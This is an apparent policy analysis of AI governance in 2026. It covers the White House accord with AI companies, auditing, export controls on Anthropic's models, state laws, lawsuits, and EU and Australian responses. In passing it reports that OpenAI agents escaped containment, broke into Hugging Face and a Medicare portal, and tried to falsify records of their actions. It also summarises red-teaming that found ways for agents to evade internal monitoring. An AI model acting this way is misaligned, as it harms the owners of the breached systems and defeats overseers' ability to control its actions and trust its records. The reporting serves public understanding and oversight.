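The Joint Commitment the companies signed left out most of that advice. It had no dates and required no public report, but the Trump administration did follow it up.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton chairs it, and Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. At the White House lunch, Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to watch over the accord. The task force is the closest thing to that committee, but it isn't clear that he meant the same body.

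Ferguson's place is potentially important because the Trade Commission is the federal body that can act against a company for deceiving consumers, which might include advertising an audit that never took place. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the commission on 29 September when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

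*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not explain what they would do about either.

On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Clayton and the national cyber director would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. If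 it works, the system would fill a large gap in the accord, under which reports go only to a company's own board. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, nine weeks after signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column of the table is an assessment of what someone outside the company could confirm.

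| Step | What the companies agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Form one by 31 December 2026 | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The roadmap, but not the standards unless the company publishes them |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
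| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January | Probably nothing |

No deadline had passed by early December, so no company had yet kept or broken a dated promise. The dates are still an improvement, because a reporter can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one in December and have no results a year later.

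The accord also does not say who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses the security of technology companies. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai describes an evaluator that helped design the controls it is checking, or one that agrees to leave the main risks out of its scope. Either could produce a favourable report and satisfy the accord. An auditor at another firm makes a similar plea for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

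Both sell audits and would benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but the worry is reasonable because it has come true before. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. The AI accord relies on auditors but has neither a ban of this kind nor an inspection board.

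Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), he sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Such a standard could develop quickly if the six companies published their roadmaps and copied the best parts of each other's.

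### Outside researchers inside the companies

While the task force was setting dates, two companies went beyond the accord's terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the July breach, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

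OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

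The agreed scope could matter more than the redactions. METR's August investigation could not examine the earlier incidents in training because OpenAI had not agreed to that. An assessor who finds a worrying message in one set of logs may need to look at another set, and a narrow agreement can prevent this. There may be no sign of a question that the scope excluded, whereas a redaction leaves a visible gap that the assessor can complain about, as METR did in August when it thought a gap mattered.

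The best evidence that this kind of access changes something comes from OpenAI. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which METR published on 22 October, describes several ways they found for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

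Outsiders found a serious weakness at OpenAI and told the public, and the company fixed it, all within a few months and without a legal order. OpenAI might have fixed the weakness anyway. It was in a part of the laboratory that pre-release tests would not reach, the same part where the July attack started.

These arrangements are weaker than bank examination in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably end or narrow them when the agreements run out. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. But examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential, so METR can tell the public things that an examiner could not.

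The accord seems to have had little influence on either arrangement. METR was already working inside OpenAI in August. Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after the White House lunch, and an agreement to give six outsiders the same access as an employee probably took longer than that to negotiate. The accord calls only for an independent assessment of whether a company's controls work.

This will make the accord's effect hard to measure. Anthropic could name METR as its auditor on 31 December and claim credit for something it was already doing. Desai would object that people who understand how models behave are not necessarily qualified to audit a company's management, or vice versa. The effect will be clearer if Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives an outsider real access for the first time.

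### OpenAI's pauses and the Paris Call

OpenAI also slowed some of its own work. Besides the two training delays after the summer, it stopped the release of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

A pause costs a company money and may help its rivals, so it is more convincing than signing a commitment. OpenAI's pause is evidence against the view that AI companies never put safety before speed. But all three decisions came before Trump published the accord, so they can't be credited to it. Outsiders also had no way to check whether OpenAI had solved the problem before it resumed.

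The companies made further promises abroad. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

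The shared alerts are the useful part, since the July breach might have done less damage if OpenAI had warned others in May, when its models first reached the open internet. However, a company can only send alerts about escapes it has noticed.

The list of signatories also limits what the Paris Call can do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both it and the White House accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call after declining to sign the accord, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. Companies can therefore choose the promises that suit them, and a customer who wants to know what a company has promised has to compare several documents that use different words for similar things.

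### How a promise can stop a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how voluntary commitments could hinder binding rules. The paper is about pollution, but its reasoning applies to any industry that fears a new law.

In their model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, because people have to organise and pay for lawyers and lobbyists. If the public does campaign, it gets a law that is stricter than what the companies offered. So the companies have a reason to offer just enough that the public decides a campaign isn't worth the effort.

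Suppose, for illustration, that a law is worth 10 to the public and the effort of campaigning for it subtracts 5. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 5. If the companies instead make a pledge worth 6, a law would add only 4. That is less than the 5 lost by campaigning, so the public doesn't campaign.

| What happens | Benefit to the public | Cost of campaign | Net result |
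|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, so the public campaigns and gets a law | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Companies keep a pledge worth 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Companies make the pledge, but the public campaigns anyway | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The public believes the pledge, but companies keep only half of it | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A pledge can benefit the public even when it prevents a law, as in the second row, where the public is better off by 1. The companies are presumably better off too, or they would have waited for the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe conditions under which everyone gains this way because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

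The companies in this example offered more than they needed to. Any pledge worth slightly more than 5 would have kept the public from campaigning, and the companies would have kept nearly all of the saving. The public's bargaining position also depends on how well organised it is. If a campaign cost only 1, the companies would have to offer more than 9.

In the last row, the companies promise 6 but deliver 3, so the public gets less than the 5 it could have had from the law it gave up. To match the law, the companies have to keep at least five-sixths of the pledge. OpenAI scored five-sixths in the 2025 study, well above the average, but that study counted evidence of compliance and did not measure how much good the promises did.

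The public loses in that row only because it doesn't know the pledge is worth 3. If it knew, it would campaign for a law, which would add 7 at a cost of 5. Public evidence of compliance therefore matters to the whole argument, and the Joint Commitment requires almost none.

A pledge can also do harm when companies keep it, because a law would usually benefit more people than those who campaign for it. Suppose an American law would be worth another 3 to people who take no part in the campaign, such as the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached, and the pledge is worth nothing to them. The total benefit would then be 8 with a law (10 plus 3, minus 5) and 6 with the pledge. The campaigners are still better off not campaigning, but the result is worse overall.

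Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested whether companies respond to the threat of a law. They found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in states where membership of conservation groups was higher. Those states may differ in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that companies restrain themselves partly because a law might otherwise force them to.

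### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known example of voluntary safety commitments. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation collapsed, and in the late 1980s its main American trade association introduced Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to the programme's principles and its codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. At first the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not publicly punish members that ignored the codes.

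*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than similar businesses were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox thought some companies had joined for the reputation and left the work to others. If customers can't tell which members follow the codes, a company that ignores the codes gets the same benefit for less money.

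Responsible Care looks better when judged by accidents instead of pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that the programme had cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so members seem to have followed the codes most closely where it was in their own interest. If AI companies behave similarly, they will work hardest to prevent failures that embarrass them or damage their own systems, and less hard to prevent harm to strangers.

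King and Lenox could do their research only because of a law Congress passed in 1986, largely in response to Bhopal, that required factories to report their toxic chemical releases each year. The government published the figures, so anyone could compare companies that had joined Responsible Care with those that had not. No national law provides comparable figures on AI agents, so a researcher repeating the study on the Joint Commitment would have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

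### When a promise becomes a law

Supporters reply that voluntary commitments often come before a law and improve it. Companies can try different methods, and legislators can see which ones work before requiring any of them. Wang and colleagues, though critical, also list this freedom to experiment as an advantage of voluntary measures.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, California made much of this a legal duty with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers must now publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

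The promise probably helped the bill in two ways. Legislators could see from the existing frameworks that writing one was feasible, which made it harder to call the bill impractical. Companies that had kept their promise also had less to lose from it. A developer that already pays for safety work may prefer a law, because it makes competitors pay too. Anthropic, which had published one of the first frameworks, endorsed the bill.

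But the law also kept the promise's main weakness: each company still writes its own framework and largely decides how strict to make it. Voluntary practice can thus make a statute more likely to pass while limiting what it requires. For example, if Congress codifies the Joint Commitment as written, the law will require companies to report to their own boards.

### Did the accord delay a law in 2026?

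The accord did not cause the failures in Congress that came before it. Senators were arguing about the bipartisan safety bill by 11 September, nearly two weeks before the state dinner where the idea for the accord took shape. Before Trump posted the text on the evening of 29 September, Cruz had blocked Warner's bill and confirmed that the bipartisan talks had stalled.

Trump had opposed a law before the accord, and he did so again at the lunch. He told reporters there was a belief "that there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House had asked for both promises and a law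 in 2023, but in 2026 it offered the promises as the better option. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, but Trump did not want anything to replace it.

This is also why the economists' model fits 2026 imperfectly. Companies in the model make promises because they fear a law, and a federal law looked unlikely while Trump was ready to veto one. A weak threat should produce a weak promise, which is what happened. But the companies also had other audiences, including voters, state legislators, courts and investors. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that expects to be sued has good reason to want an independent audit to show a judge.

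The accord did not stop people from campaigning either, and if the companies hoped it would calm everyone down, it had not done so by December. The share of Americans who named AI as a priority was still rising in early October. Cantwell published her principles a week after the lunch, and the House caucus followed in November.

The accord could matter more in 2027. The new Congress begins on 3 January, between the two sets of deadlines, and Democrats will control its committees, so a campaign for a law should cost less than before. If it costs 3 in the example above instead of 5, a pledge worth 6 no longer stops the public from campaigning, because a law would add 4. But if the risk of a veto by Trump cuts the chance of success to a half, the expected gain falls to 2 and the campaign is again not worth the cost. Whether to campaign could then depend on the quality of the audits. If they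 turn out to be empty and people conclude that the pledge is worth only 2, the expected gain from a law rises to 4, and a campaign is worthwhile despite the risk of a veto.

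## Where have governments compelled AI developers to act?

Governments sometimes forced AI companies to act in 2026, even though Congress passed no new law. The US administration, which opposed regulating AI, took the most drastic American action in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The signing was originally planned for 21 May, with technology executives present, but was postponed, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

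Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), government experts run classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can then use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before hackers get it. The public gets access after the partners, so it may wait longer than 30 days.

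A developer can decline to take part, and the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Within six weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But even with the instruction, prosecutors still had to prove human intent.

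### How two Anthropic models went offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

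An official told Solender and Curi that another company had claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter after that request failed. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

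The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

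The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two other new steps. The department treated an AI model as a controlled technology in its own right, and treated using the model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

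Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts, and on 18 June they asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and had not needed to. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

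On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick lifted the controls four days later and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. On the first day of the shutdown, the official who spoke to Solender and Curi had said that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If that is why officials lifted the controls, the shutdown gave the government time but did not necessarily make either model safer.

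### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model the next day. Google also gave the government early access to a model that month.

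It is hard to call OpenAI's arrangement simply voluntary. The company may have agreed willingly, to build a good relationship or because it shared the concern about hacking, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight after refusing a request. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the route in Trump's order.

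### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government decides in practice which models need review, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He adds that the government has also shown what can happen to a company that refuses its demands.

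The argument also has support on the right. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

The comparison with licensing is limited because no general law requires companies to get permission before releasing an AI model. The administration also does not seem to have objected publicly to the release of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI admitted that the model was harder to monitor. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so they may not cover that problem.

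In other ways the arrangement gives companies less protection than a licence would. A licence applicant normally knows the standard, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's approach "arbitrary" because the government acted after a release and without clear rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies.

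Officials with that much discretion can favour friends or punish enemies. Conner points out that before an election, an administration could secretly make its own party a trusted partner and leave out the other. The suspicion of punishment is stronger in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February, after a dispute over military use of its models. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the administration also restricted OpenAI, which is some evidence that it really was worried about hacking.

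Just Security argued that Trump's order did not rely on any law that would support a permit system, and that courts would quickly block such a system without one. Courts have had little to rule on because the administration lifted the export controls within three weeks and OpenAI complied with a request. To get a ruling, a company would have to refuse to comply and risk its next launch.

Conner, one of the main critics of the government's action, says another administration might also have restricted Mythos. He proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, which lost the most from the action, took a similar position on the night it shut down its models. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

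### The rules nobody can read

The administration finished its framework for testing models by the start of August but did not publish it. The companies at the White House meeting that month agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but companies that weren't invited did not know what was in it. Solender and Curi reported that the government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and that several officials would take part in reviews.

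The threshold is classified, so a small developer cannot easily tell whether the framework applies to its model. In September a source told Solender and Curi that the definition amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework also lacked a public standard for reporting incidents, even though the administration finished it after the Hugging Face breach became public.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and who could use them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the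 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

The government had to list the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarises the list in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is the seven-page framework, and another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority. An executive order cannot create new powers, so critics would still want to know which statute authorises it.

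Officials have a fair case for withholding the list of partners, since it comes from companies' confidential customer lists and a hostile government could use it to choose targets. It is less clear why the whole framework has to be secret. Trump's order classified the hacking tests but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### What California and New York require

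States have acted more conventionally, by passing laws that apply to every company above a certain size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

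New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but with a shorter reporting deadline, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the summer's attacks.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
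| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU's AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers some of what happens inside the laboratory. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This requirement could apply to OpenAI's prototype.

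The reporting rule fits the July breach less well. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that escapes control but injures nobody generally does not count as a critical safety incident. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records of their actions, though lawyers could dispute whether that met the exception. Solender and Curi reported that the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

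The legislators set the threshold so high because a duty to report every odd action by an agent would overwhelm a small state office with paperwork, and companies had warned about the burden. But the July breach shows that waiting for deaths or enormous losses can leave out incidents that hurt nobody but that regulators would want to hear about as warnings.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI the day before the Senate hearing. The group argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

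California's computer-crime law applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a system, or causes someone to access it, without permission. OpenAI would probably reply that its agents acted on their own, but LASST relies on a newer state law, also in force since January, that bars developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

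The newer law removes one defence, but that may not settle the case, because LASST still has to prove what the computer-crime law requires, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until days after the attack had ended. LASST could answer that the company knew in May and June that its models were reaching the open internet and kept running them. A court would then have to decide whether knowing about a general danger is the same as knowingly causing a particular break-in. OpenAI can also question whether LASST is entitled to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face.

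Liu reported that LASST is seeking only an injunction, not damages. The law already forbids OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, but an injunction would let a judge punish the company for doing so without waiting for a new lawsuit. If the case proceeds over OpenAI's objections, LASST could also demand internal documents, and it might get some of the records that members of Congress requested by letter and did not receive.

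California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. Holtzclaw (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that Bonta accused the company of selling AI products without adequate safeguards. This is the most serious action any American authority has taken over the July breach of Hugging Face. Because an attorney general sues on behalf of the public, Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI's agents harmed him. California law also lets him seek financial penalties for many kinds of business misconduct.

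Both cases will probably be slow, as Paul Ohm warned senators, and OpenAI may release several more models before either reaches trial.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, well before the attacks. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

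The Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. It could fine a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation would be 0.005 per cent of that turnover.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. A formal request for information under the Act is stronger than a letter from a member of Congress because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

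The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. It seems to fit OpenAI's prototype well, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that agents attacking a real company over the internet were being tested in real world conditions in the ordinary sense. The companies could reply that the Act defines the phrase more narrowly, as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody planned for the agents to get out. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for tests on a model already on sale, because it covers only work done before release.

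Developers need to find out how dangerous a model is before they sell it, and they may run fewer tests if every worrying result could lead to a fine. This is a good reason to protect research by giving companies freedom over what they test, but a much weaker reason to excuse carelessness about where they test it, since a laboratory that studies a virus still has to contain it.

OpenAI may also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks earlier, and most of the other cases the company has disclosed date from May or June. The Commission could still examine whether the company's controls were adequate after 2 August.

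### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay mattered even if the agent did little damage, because the government could not look for other damage or fix the security gap until it knew about the break-in.

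Australia had few legal means to compel AI developers to act. In December 2025 its government had decided to rely mostly on existing laws and dropped earlier plans for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. Its privacy law can require an organisation to report a leak of personal data it holds, but does not require a foreign developer to report that its agent broke into the organisation's systems.

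A Senate inquiry led by the Greens, a minor party, invited Altman and Amodei to a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. Neither agreed to go (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic both said the invitation had come too late, and OpenAI gave the same reason for Altman's absence from the hearing in Washington the day before. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said, "This can't all be done behind closed doors".

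Anthropic asked for another date and said it would send executives. OpenAI arranged for Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to fly to Sydney and appear on 6 October before a separate committee of both chambers. Parliament had set up that committee in August to study AI's opportunities and risks and report by 30 November. The committee had not asked either company's chief executive to appear.

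An Australian Senate committee can summon a witness who is in Australia, and refusing to appear can be a criminal offence. It has no practical way to force someone to travel from California. Australia could do more by regulating companies that sell AI there, since a company that ignored the rules would risk losing customers. Information Age reported that by November the government was planning some kind of crackdown. New rules would come too late for the June breach.

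### What made compulsion possible

The table compares the cases as of early December. Times for California and the EU start from OpenAI's admission on 21 July.

| Case | Legal power already available | Speed | What the public could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic | Yes, on a disputed reading of the law | Shortly after the models' release | Mainly Anthropic's account | Two models offline for over two weeks |
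| GPT-5.6 | No order; export controls as a possible threat | Before the launch | OpenAI's statements | General release delayed by 13 days |
| California's lawsuit | Yes | Almost four months after OpenAI's admission | Court proceedings | No judgment yet |
| European Union | Yes, but possibly not over research | Questions within about three months | Press reports | Formal investigations planned |
| Australia | Very little over a foreign developer | Hearings within weeks of learning of the breach | Public hearings | New rules under discussion |

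Lutnick acted fastest. He could send a letter under a law Congress had passed in 2018, without needing anyone else's vote. His action was also among the least transparent. California and the EU had to move more slowly, partly because they published rules and gave companies a chance to defend themselves.

A government that has this power may not use it. The letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. On the same reading of the law, the Commerce Department could have required a licence for foreign staff to work on OpenAI's prototype after the July breach, but it does not appear to have done so. The department may have seen little point once the attack was over and OpenAI was cooperating. Export controls are also designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they would not have stopped American staff from running the same test. A less charitable explanation is that the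 administration was on worse terms with Anthropic. Two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The June action fits poorly with the theory that politicians act only when voters care, because AI was still a low priority for most Americans and the agent attacks had not yet become public. Officials acted after a company privately warned of a national security threat. That is consistent with the view that the administration will intervene over hacking by foreigners but is much less willing to accept general rules for AI companies. But this is only one episode, and the Federal Trade Commission also used compulsory powers in response to the attacks when it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

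California and Europe had passed their main AI laws before the attacks became public, so officials already had laws to enforce. This comparison does not show why those legislatures acted sooner than Congress. But it counts against a simple economic explanation, because California passed SB 53 even though many of the largest AI companies are based in the state and pay taxes there.

These are also cases in which officials tried to act. A fair test of what leads governments to compel developers would also include countries where agents caused harm and the government did nothing. Some of those cases may be unknown, since Australia took about three months to find out about its own case.

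There is also no good evidence yet that compulsion made AI agents less likely to attack anyone. The export controls took two models away from their users, but officials have not published what the controls achieved. The EU's planned investigations could be more informative because the Commission would be asking two competitors about similar incidents under the same law. An early sign of this would be whether the Commission learns how often models used inside Anthropic had exceeded their authorised limits, a count the company did not give House Democrats in August.
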